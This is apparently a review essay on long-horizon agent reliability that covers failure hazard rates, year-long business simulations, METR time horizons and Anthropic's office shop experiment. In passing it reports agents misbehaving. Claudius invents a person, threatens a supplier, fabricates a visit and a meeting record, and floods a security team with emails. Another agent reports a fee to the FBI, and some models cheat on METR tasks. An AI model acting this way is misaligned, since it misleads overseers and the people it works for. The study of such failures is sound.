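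The largest study with proper survival curves, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), used an unusual task adapted from the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. Runs that reached the end were censored. Across 84,540 runs with eight older or smaller models, about 6% took the smaller reward at the first step and about 17% had taken it by the end, so the average hazard after the first step was below 1% per step.

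The apparent steep fall in the hazard may come at least partly from mixing eight models and many different instructions. Some models tended to give in immediately and others rarely did, so the surviving runs came increasingly from models that rarely gave in, as in the example of easy and hard tasks. Bogdanov and colleagues partly addressed this problem by estimating how each condition changes the risk, but they warn that the setting does not stand in for real deployment.

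Two studies claim to find the opposite. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, none from the current generation, in more than 10,000 runs on synthetic tasks. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal reads as a rising hazard. But Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover after an error. If so, accuracy would fall even if the hazard, which concerns only runs that are still error-free, stayed constant, because more and more runs would already have gone wrong.

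Another of Mittal's experiments is better evidence. Agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, finding each link only by inspecting the one before it, so a 16-step task is much like an 8-step task that continues. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at 2 and 4 steps, but succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps and 13% at 16. Those rates imply a risk of failure of about 3% per step between steps 4 and 8 and about 21% per step after that. The numbers are rough because there were few runs at each length, and one small model did better at 16 steps than at 4.

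Khanal and colleagues ran 23,392 attempts by ten models on tasks in four ranges of length and concluded that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. Qwen3 30B's success did fall faster, from 76% on short tasks to 22% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard predicts 33%. But average success across all ten models fell more slowly than predicted, from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, where a constant hazard predicts 34%, and it did not fall further on very long tasks. Since each range contains different tasks, neither comparison can establish how the hazard changes within a task.

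Failure could plausibly become more likely as work goes on because one mistake makes the next more likely. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared agents' steps with the usual route to a solution and estimated that each step off that route raises the chance that the next is also off it by 22.7 percentage points. Similarly, past mistakes made new ones more likely in the running-total experiments. But this effect begins only after the first deviation, so it better explains why agents fail to recover than why a sound run goes wrong later rather than sooner.

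In simulated businesses, the timing of failure depends largely on the environment. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), ten of 90 year-long runs ended in bankruptcy. Two of these, both by GPT-5.5, went bankrupt on day 17 because customer payments took weeks to arrive and the agent ran out of money first. An agent that survives this early cash shortage faces a lower risk afterwards, however well its competence holds up. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) used a simulation in which an agent runs the finances of a small lender for up to 132 months through three economic crises, and reported the share of runs that reached months 32, 59 and 112. That share is likely to drop around each crisis, and the drops would reflect the crisis schedule more than the agent.

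Other simulations have few runs, which limits what they can show. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs went bankrupt around day 190, while the third finished with $11.31 million. The similar timing might mean that the risk of failure rises in the middle of the year, or it might be a coincidence.

### What a sound measurement would need

A researcher first has to decide what counts as failure. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a run went bankrupt only after ten overdrawn mornings in a row. Seventeen of the 90 runs were overdrawn at some point, and one run by Claude Opus 4.6 survived the year despite 15 scattered overdrafts. Year-end survival is 89% if failure means bankruptcy and 81% if it means the first overdraft. When agents can recover, a curve of first failures makes them look less reliable than they are, so the researcher also needs to estimate the recovery rate.

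Failures are hard to date because the original error can occur long before it becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced errors back through 95 failed runs, using Claude as the annotator. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and it typically took another 67% of the run's length to become visible. Dating failures by their symptoms would place most of them late and suggest a rising hazard, while dating them by their origin would place most of them early. The study can't show whether the hazard rises or falls, because it includes no successful runs and estimating a hazard requires counting all the runs still at risk.

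Agents also end runs themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to several days. They stress that an agent that can complete a task may not be able to keep working for the whole period. In their tests, GPT-6 Astra kept to the requested time and Claude Fable did not. If the job was to keep working, a run that the agent abandons early should count as a failure. Recording it as censored would reward agents for quitting before they could make a mistake.

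To separate a failure rate that changes during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths, each a continuation of the one before, with repeated runs at every length. Researchers could also insert errors at different points to learn whether agents recover less well late in a run. For an ongoing role, such as running a shop, they could hand the shop as it stands on day 200 to both the agent that has been running it and a fresh copy with the same records. If the fresh copy fails less often over the next month, the old agent has deteriorated. If both fail equally often, the problem is the state of the shop.

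Such experiments are expensive, and running more agents for less time cannot replace them. A hundred agents that each work for a month provide about as many days of operation as eight agents that each work for a year, but no information about the hazard on day 200.

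## What year-long business simulations show

Running an agent for a year per test is impractical, so researchers simulate the year in hours or days. A small business suits these tests because each decision is easy but has lasting consequences. The final balance is a single number that reflects both what the agent did and what it failed to do over the year.

### Breakdowns at the first vending machine

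In the original Vending-Bench of February 2025, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep a vending machine running. It found wholesalers on the web, ordered from them by email, and instructed a second agent that filled the machine, set prices and collected cash. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes. Its score was its final net worth, which was its cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices.

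Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person with no knowledge of the task play for five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, and the person finished with $844. These totals exaggerate the model's lead because the person got through only 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. In its worst run, the model made no sales and finished with $476.

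Every model broke down in some runs, and the breakdowns usually began in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. They could come later in the day, so the second agent reported it had nothing to put in the machine. A person would have waited or checked again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. In one of its runs, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing out the names of its tools instead of using them.

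Few of these agents recovered. One based on Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up on the business by message 245, and it didn't work out from an email's date that its goods had arrived until after message 1,000. In terms of the two-state model, a small error was enough to put these agents off course, and their recovery rate was very low.

The final score understated the agents' failures because an idle agent lost only $2 a day and would take 250 days to run out of money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had 95% of its starting capital at the end of the run in which it sold nothing.

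### Higher scores and steadier runs

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but lasts a simulated year, unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. It is also harder because suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. However, agents get better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and agents are scored only on their bank balance on the last day.

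As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. If all the leading models work steadily, steadiness can't explain why GPT-6 Astra earns about twice as much as ninth-place GPT-5.5, so differences among the top scores may now reflect business skill more than endurance.

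The published figures support the claim about steadiness. Andon Labs reports a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, or 7% of its average. If one run in five had ended near zero, the spread would be more than 20% of the average under any of the usual definitions. None of the ten leading models has a spread above 19%, so none had a run like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst. A model could still have broken down halfway through the year without it showing in these averages.

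The final balance doesn't show when an agent earned its money. Suppose one agent makes $40 a day all year and finishes with $15,100. Another makes $80 a day for 187 days, then stops working, pays the $2 daily fee for the remaining 178 days, and also finishes with about $15,100. An owner would want to know which agent she had, because the second earns twice as much per day but keeps working for only about half the year.

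### Bankruptcies in harder businesses

A vending machine is a forgiving business because its only fixed cost is $2 a day. In *CEO-Bench*, by researchers at Princeton University, an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It pays for advertising, product development and computing capacity immediately, but revenue arrives later, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations. Of 48 runs by 16 models, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million, and their best results were $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8.

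GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs, although it was one of the ten steady models in Vending-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 was also one of the ten, but it went bankrupt in two of three runs of the software company simulation and two of five in *E-Commerce Bench*. Staying solvent for a year in one business is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will do in another.

These bankruptcies don't necessarily show that the models lose competence over time. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice in *E-Commerce Bench*, both times on day 17, long before it could have lost track of a year's work. The Princeton researchers shortened their simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with. If length were the main problem, the short version should have been much easier. But 50 days may be too short for a new company to earn back what it spends on finding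 customers, so the result would be more informative if compared with the score of a sound strategy over the same 50 days.

Over the full 500 days, a simple program beat every model, finishing with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. The researchers tried many versions of the program in the simulation and reported the best one, while each model had only three attempts and had to discover how the market worked during the run. The program's win is therefore weaker evidence that the agents lack persistence, even though a fixed rule always follows the same plan.

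### Busy all year and still behind

Shi and colleagues measured persistence directly in a simulated online shop where the agent could act twice a day for 365 days. For every 30-day stretch, they calculated the share of these opportunities in which the agent used at least one tool, and the lowest share of the year was the agent's score. The three human participants scored 100%. Scores for the sixteen combinations of model and scaffold, each run three times, ranged from 11% to 99%.

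Persistence explains only part of the gap between the models and people. With the minimal scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol was active in at least 99% of its opportunities in every 30-day stretch and used its tools 7,257 times, not far short of the 8,311 for the human participants. It finished with 40,890 yuan, while the human participants averaged 217,610. Qwen3.7-Max with the richer scaffold was active only 22% of the time in its quietest stretch, yet it finished with 59,460 yuan, more than any other combination of model and scaffold. A simple rule that checked the shop every day finished with 24,480 yuan, and ten of the sixteen combinations did better.

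The human participants did better largely because they changed what they sold. As they earned more cash, they tried more expensive products, and they went back to cheap, fast-selling ones when the results were disappointing. In June their average listing was in more demand than 56% of the catalogue. By December and January this figure had risen above 80%, while the models improved by a smaller amount or less consistently.

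Whether this gap is a failure of coherence depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues count revising a plan as evidence comes in as part of strategic coherence, so an agent that never notices the winter season is incoherent by their definition. An employer might say that the agent is a poor buyer. Their definition is broad enough to include most of business skill, so the simulation can't show that coherence and business skill are separate abilities.

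An agent that does less is not always failing. In its best run of the software company simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420 and finished with eleven times its starting cash. This made sense because only cash on the last day counted. The software company and Vending-Bench 2 both have an end date that the agent knows, so a good player sells off the business as the date approaches. An ongoing role has no such date, and the owner of a real company would not want to lose every customer.

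### Forgotten facts and broken rules

Some failures are clearly failures of coherence. In one run of the simulated shop, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded on day 282 that the year would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days left, and noticed its mistake only after day 285 had passed. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, although demand for each product was independent of the others. It cut the shop from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

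*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness with a simulated startup. An agent runs the company for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, choosing which contracts to accept. About a third of the clients are dishonest and at least triple the work after the agent accepts a contract, making the deadline nearly impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a file of its own notes, so if it doesn't write down which clients cheated it, it will probably work for them again.

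Twelve models ran the company three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 just over $1 million, while seven models ended with less money, on average, than they started with. In two-thirds of the runs, the model never named a client to avoid in its notes. He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, but this is a correlation, and stronger models may take more notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and lost nearly half of its capital.

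Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ignored its own notes. In one run, it wrote on turn 7 that it should do one task at a time, then accepted four on turn 8. According to He and colleagues, coherence requires an agent to notice a fact, record it, retrieve it and act on it, and models fail at different steps. This breakdown is useful for diagnosing an agent, but the Sonnet example is less convincing because the agents' instructions told them to run several tasks at once when possible. Sonnet may have broken its own rule to follow those instructions. A better example is Claude Opus 4.6, which blacklisted a dishonest client and then accepted another contract from that client in August.

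Giving agents more of their history did not solve the problem. He et al. repeated the test with four models and windows of 20 to 50 turns. GPT-5.4 did best with 20 turns and the other three did best with 30, and each model did worse when its window was longer than that. Backlund and Petersson had found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini, which earned less with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. Both results fit context rot, but they come from a few runs of models that are no longer the best.

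### Scoring skills separately

*E-Commerce Bench*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, separates the parts of a final score more fully than the other simulations do. An agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online stores for a year, buying from 576 suppliers, about a quarter of them fraudulent. The researchers ran 18 models five times each and scored negotiation, fraud avoidance, solvency, efficiency, operations and learning as well as profit.

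No model was good at everything. GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, finishing with 1.43 million yuan, but 18% of the money it spent on orders went to fraudulent suppliers, and it ranked 16th of 18 on fraud avoidance. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best negotiator and lost only 0.1% of its spending to fraud, but it finished in the middle of the rankings with 259,000 yuan. Profit therefore isn't a reliable measure of any one business skill, and it is even less reliable as a measure of coherence.

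The learning score comes closest to measuring sustained competence. Each time an agent bought an item again from the same honest supplier, the researchers compared the price with the lowest the agent had already paid that supplier for it. The score is the average overpayment divided by the average expected if the same prices had come in random order. A score of 1 means the agent did no better than random order, and a lower score means it used its experience to bargain prices down. Sixteen of the 18 models scored above 1, and the median was 1.37.

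Other measures also got worse during the year. Sixteen models won a smaller share of the possible discount in the second half than in the first, and for 17 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. This qualifies the finding that top models no longer degrade, because an agent can use its tools as often in November as in March and still make worse deals.

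The cause is less clear. The scaffold deleted the oldest messages when the context window filled up, so an agent could easily lose the record of a good price, and only 2.1% of all tool calls went to the notes that would have preserved it. The researchers say their results can't distinguish this explanation from others. They also have a stake in the result, since their own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the best score, 0.83, and was one of only two models to score below 1, so an independent team should repeat the measurement.

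*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, traces an agent's gains and losses to particular decisions about sourcing, pricing and recovery in a simulated export business. Across 15 models, 51% of runs lost money, and average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. The stronger models invested their capital, sold what they bought and kept their margins, while weaker ones left money idle, cut prices too far or broke trade rules and paid fines. Most of these failures are errors of judgment that an agent could make in its first week.

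### What the scores are measured against

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year of Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI cites this estimate and concludes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. GPT-6 Astra earned $15,515, about a quarter of the estimated human earnings. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to past records, and it rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the best score would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

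The $63,000 is an estimate of what one strategy would earn, not an average of what people earned by running the machine for a year. Such an estimate depends on what the imagined manager knows on the first day. If he already knows which products sell, at what price and where to buy them, he skips the months of searching that an agent or a human newcomer would need. An estimated ceiling can also be far above anything achieved in practice. The Princeton researchers estimated that their simulated software company could earn at most about $2.2 billion, 140 times what their best fixed rule earned.

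The table shows how much the choice of reference point affects the verdict on the best model.

| Simulation | Best model's result | Reference point | Model's share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlund and Petersson | $2,218, average of five runs | $844, one person new to the task | 263% |
| Andon Labs | $15,515, average of five runs | $63,000, estimate for a strong strategy | 25% |
| *CEO-Bench* | $12.6 million, best of three runs | $15.8 million, best of many versions of a fixed rule | 80% |
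| Shi and colleagues | 59,460 yuan, average of three runs | 217,610 yuan, average of three people new to online selling | 27% |
| Pan and colleagues | $188,488, average | Best strategy written by experts | Under 50% |

Weak human baselines can make models look better against people than they should. One person who spent five hours on an unfamiliar task made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look better than a human manager. In the simulated shop, beginners beat the best model, and experienced sellers might have had an even larger lead. Strategies written as programs are cheaper to test and easier to repeat. Pan and colleagues allowed theirs to use only information that the agents could also see, but the people who write such strategies may still know more about how the simulation works than any agent can learn during a run.

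### Simulated suppliers and small samples

A simulated market can also reward behaviour that would fail in a real one. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails and set each product's normal price, price sensitivity and base sales. The Princeton researchers object that a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. The Qwen team makes a similar objection to both versions and adds that such suppliers behave differently from run to run. This matters most for Vending-Bench 2, because if the top models lead because of how they negotiate, the ranking partly depends on how a language model plays a supplier.

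Newer simulations address the problem by using fixed rules to make decisions. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a program sets every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decision into words. The researchers also gave the year's sales festivals fictional names so that a model couldn't base its prices on what it had learned about real ones. Pan and colleagues tested whether neglecting the business or exploiting the simulation would be profitable, a check every benchmark of this kind needs.

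Each model gets only three to five runs, because a single run can take thousands of messages and cost hundreds of dollars. If none of five runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Differences between neighbouring ranks are often unreliable. Qwen3.7-Max beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 12% in the simulated shop with the richer scaffold, but the standard deviation of Qwen's three results was 55% of their average.

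Small samples matter even more when researchers report the best run, as the Princeton team does in its main ranking. The best of three runs reflects peak ability more than sustained competence. GPT-5.6 Sol's best result was $11.3 million, but its average is about $3.8 million if its two bankrupt companies count as zero. All runs of the software company also used the same random seed, which determines the simulation's chance events, so the results don't show how the models would do with different luck.

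## One ability or two

METR's time horizon and Vending-Bench 2 cover some of the same models, the first on bounded tasks and the second over a simulated year in business. If one underlying skill drives both results, sustained competence will come with better models, and a forecaster can estimate either result from the other. If separate skills drive them, a model can gain peak ability while its sustained competence stands still. Four questions help to tell these possibilities apart:

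- Do models come in the same order on bounded tasks as in long simulations?
- Do the two kinds of score improve at the same rate?
- Can a change such as better notes raise one score and leave the other alone?
- Does one score predict the other for a new model?

Most of the answers have to come from measurements that researchers took for other purposes.

### Five models on both scales

METR's earlier suite has time horizons for only two of the ten models at the top of Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview has the longest horizon in that suite, but the reference page *Andon Labs* describes a different test for it, Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete at the same location, so its earnings are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reproduces balances from May 2026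 for three more models that METR has measured.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | $6,144 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 hours | $5,940 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 4.0 hours | $5,478 |

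Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Four of the five models differ by one place between the two lists, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Two random orders of five models would agree at least this well about one time in 15.

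The disagreements mean little. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon is 14% longer than GPT-5.4's, but METR corrected recent models' horizons by up to 20% in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends on how METR scores its cheating. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the confidence intervals very wide, and its analyst thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

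The agreement doesn't mean much either, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Ranking the five models by release month alone, with the two February models tied, gives a correlation of 0.82 with their balances, so the time horizon orders the balances no better than release date does. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates show inflated correlations, citing METR's horizons, which go back to a 2019 model. Adding older models from the 63 that Andon Labs has ranked would probably raise the correlation for this reason alone.

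### A doubling and a steady sum

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 at 131 days, or about 17% growth a month. The best balance in Vending-Bench 2 rises by a steady $822 a month, which is 15% of Gemini 3 Pro's balance but only 5% of GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. Sustained competence therefore seems to be falling behind.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two scores use different units. Human hours have no upper limit, but one vending machine has a limited number of customers, and a model with twice the ability need not earn twice the money. If one skill drives both scores and each doubling of the horizon adds about $3,500 to the balance, a doubling every 131 days would add a little over $800 a month, which is close to what Andon Labs observes. In the table, a doubling goes with roughly $2,300, but five models are too few to establish the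 rate. Two unrelated skills that happened to improve at the same time could also produce these trends.

A better comparison is how long agents keep working properly. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. The leading models in Vending-Bench 2 work steadily for all 365 days, at least a 3.6-fold increase in about 19 months. METR's trend implies about a 20-fold increase over the same period. But the simulation stops after a year, so nobody knows how long the leading models would have lasted. Some of the gain also comes from better tools for notes and reminders.

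### Changing the notes but not the model

Changing only an agent's memory can test whether sustained competence and peak ability are separate. He et al. did this in their simulated startup by varying how many past turns the agent could see. Raising the number from 20 to 30 increased average final funds by 123% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 27% for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 got worse. It issued fewer commands per turn, never learned to accept, staff and start a contract in a single turn, and completed over 60% less work.

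A task that ends within 20 turns loses no history, so this change could not affect the agent's score on it. The same model can therefore become much better or worse at a year of work without any change in its ability on short tasks. The size of the effect is less certain, since each average covers only three runs and GPT-5.4 Mini went bankrupt in two of its three runs at the standard setting.

This separates short work from long work, which is a weaker result than separating bounded tasks from ongoing roles. METR's longest tasks may also exceed an agent's memory, so better notes might help there too. Shi and colleagues found that the richer scaffold raised average net assets by half in their simulated shop, but they didn't test it on bounded tasks. Running the same agents on METR's tasks and a business simulation, with and without notes, would show directly whether notes help on both.

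### Forecasting a new model

A straight line through the four older models in the table, with balance plotted against the logarithm of the horizon, predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will finish with about $7,700. It finished with $9,619, 25% more. A line based on release month predicts about $7,600, so knowing the horizon would hardly have improved the forecast. The horizon-based forecast would have been right if the model's horizon were 26 hours, which is possible if METR's treatment of cheating made the measured horizon too short.

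Even bounded tests predict each other imperfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports predictions of METR's horizons from one other benchmark at a time. The median R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, was 0.62. The benchmarks that did better had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so their lead was probably noise. If horizons accounted for 62% of the variation in simulated profits, they would predict profits as well as a typical benchmark predicts horizons, but one forecast isn't enough to tell whether they do.

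### The case for one ability

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. In Epoch AI's collection, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, and it is still 0.68 when they come from different fields, such as maths and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* investigates why using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. All of its main weights are positive and similar in size, so it amounts to a general score.

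A single skill behind this general score would explain why breakdowns in the vending-machine simulations became rarer as models improved. Sinha and colleagues found, in tests with running totals, that training models to reason before answering also made some of them less likely to repeat their own past mistakes. If general reasoning brings that ability with it, models don't need specific training to add up a list for a hundred turns.

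But scores can also rise together because developers work on everything at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers have to fund each improvement separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI's analyst leans slightly towards the contingent world because of the second component. Models that score high on it tend to do well on computer-based agent tasks and poorly on vision and advanced maths. The top five are all versions of Claude, whose developer has concentrated on coding agents. The component is only borderline significant, and the analyst calls it weak evidence.

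A common factor also doesn't show that there is only one ability. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, general intelligence describes the correlations between abilities, not how many there are. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but arithmetic and vocabulary are still different abilities.

The result also depends on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It argues that this kind of analysis needs tests covering nearly all the relevant abilities. None of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component lasts a simulated year, so that analysis could hardly have found a separate factor for sustained competence.

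### The case for two

The running-total experiments give the clearest evidence that skill at a single step does not determine skill at a sequence of steps. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right but usually went wrong within 15 turns. This is weaker evidence about current models, because reasoning greatly increased the number of turns that could be completed reliably.

Some models with nearly equal time horizons also perform very differently when running a simulated startup for a year. METR estimates a 50% horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4 and 5 hours 50 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's 80% horizon is longer, at 90 minutes against 54. In the simulated startup, GPT-5.4 finished with just over $1 million on average and no bankruptcies, while Gemini went bankrupt in two of three runs. With so few runs, this difference in bankruptcies could be chance. If both models were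 equally likely to go bankrupt and two of the six runs did, both would be Gemini's one time in five.

The difference in habits is harder to explain by luck. GPT-5.4 wrote notes about 11 times per 100 turns and usually inspected a contract before accepting it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did either. Gemini's weakness may be easier to fix than a missing ability, because a scaffold could require an agent to inspect contracts and keep notes.

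Newer models can also do worse. Andon Labs reported in *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that the model was "much worse" on Vending-Bench than GPT-5.5 and its own predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the two best models in METR's trial of the expenditure horizon, a bounded research task. Andon Labs also found Claude Opus 4.8 more aligned than earlier Claude models. If some of those models made money through tactics that it avoided, its lower balance partly reflects better conduct.

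The weak results in METR's tests of judgment suggest that high scores on checkable work don't guarantee good judgment. But those tests used bounded tasks, so they are evidence that peak ability has several parts and don't show whether sustained competence is separate from it.

Models also rank differently across long simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished Vending-Bench 2 with $7,204, ahead of GPT-5.4. In the simulated startup, it averaged $103,000, about a tenth of GPT-5.4's result, and went bankrupt in two of three runs. A single skill at long work would not easily produce opposite rankings, which makes it harder to argue that there are exactly two abilities.

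### A bundle of abilities

The evidence best fits a third view, that sustained competence consists of several abilities, some of which also help on bounded tasks. The shared abilities would make the scores rise together, and the others would allow models with equal horizons to perform very differently over a year. One version of this view is the series of steps from noticing a fact to acting on it, which He and colleagues call a pipeline. A pipeline can be no more reliable than its least reliable stage. If each of four stages independently works 90% of the time, the pipeline works 66% of the time. If three are perfect and the fourth works 40% of the time, the pipeline works 40% of the time, although the stages average 85%.

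A weakness in each part of the bundle should have different effects. If memory is the weak part, better notes should help on long tasks but not on tasks that fit within the context window, and most failures should involve facts that are no longer in the window. The results from varying the number of visible turns support the first prediction. They also show that more history can hurt, which agrees with Backlund and Petersson's comment on the Latent Space podcast that long context windows can drive agents into meltdown loops.

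Self-checking should help on both kinds of work, because catching an error before it does damage is useful in an afternoon's programming and in a year of running a shop. Improvements in self-checking would therefore raise both scores, which could explain some of the common factor.

Recovery matters only after something has gone wrong, so two agents that make errors equally often but differ in how well they recover should perform similarly on short tasks and less similarly as the work gets longer. In the simulated startup, Grok 4.20 correctly noted that its money would last one more month. Then, with six days of money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully. It left another contract neither finished nor cancelled for 81 days, until it went bankrupt. More memory would not have helped, because the agent had already written down the problem.

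Poor priorities should show up early, though their effects can take longer to appear. The best models in the startup pulled ahead after about 60 days because they had concentrated on one or two clients. Each success built trust, which eventually cut the work on that client's contracts by up to half. Agents that spread their work across many clients never got this benefit, and their growing payroll drained their funds. This decline can look like a loss of competence over time, but an early choice of clients caused it.

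An agent that learns on the job should make better decisions late in a task than early on, and should beat a fresh copy that takes over without its notes. Most models in *E-Commerce Bench* failed the first part of this test, since they didn't get better prices from suppliers they already knew. But an agent can still make money without learning. In the simulated startup, Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn and accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients, and all 12 contracts failed. It still nearly doubled its starting money because it completed enough other work to absorb the losses.

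Long bounded tasks could help separate these parts. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, in which agents work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The best model scored 56% as of July 2026. Such work tests memory, self-checking and recovery, but the goal is fixed and there are no clients to choose between or suppliers to learn about. If models ranked the same on MirrorCode as on METR's shorter tasks, but differently in business simulations, the gap would more likely come from setting priorities and learning on the job than from the length of the work.

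## Agents kept running on real work

Simulated customers and suppliers do only what their designers allowed for, so since 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had agents run real shops for months at a time. In the same period, programmers have kept agents working on single software projects for days or weeks. The software projects have gone much better than the shops. Comparing the two helps show how much of an agent's sustained competence comes from the model and how much from the way people organize its work.

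### A month in charge of an office fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent searched the web for products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesalers.

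The agent handled many individual requests well. When somebody asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. But the shop lost money, mostly because the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes, a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

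It also failed to stick to good decisions. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. One customer pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. The agent agreed, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Serval's ledger model also sometimes returned to the right number after a single reminder and then went wrong again.

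The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have visited the home address of the Simpsons, a cartoon family, to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed the date was April Fool's Day, recorded an imaginary meeting at which security had explained everything as a joke, and went back to work. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered, so an owner could hardly rely on a similar recovery.

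Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but expected that better instructions and tools would fix many of the failures. It also suspected that a model trained to be a helpful assistant gives in too easily to customers.

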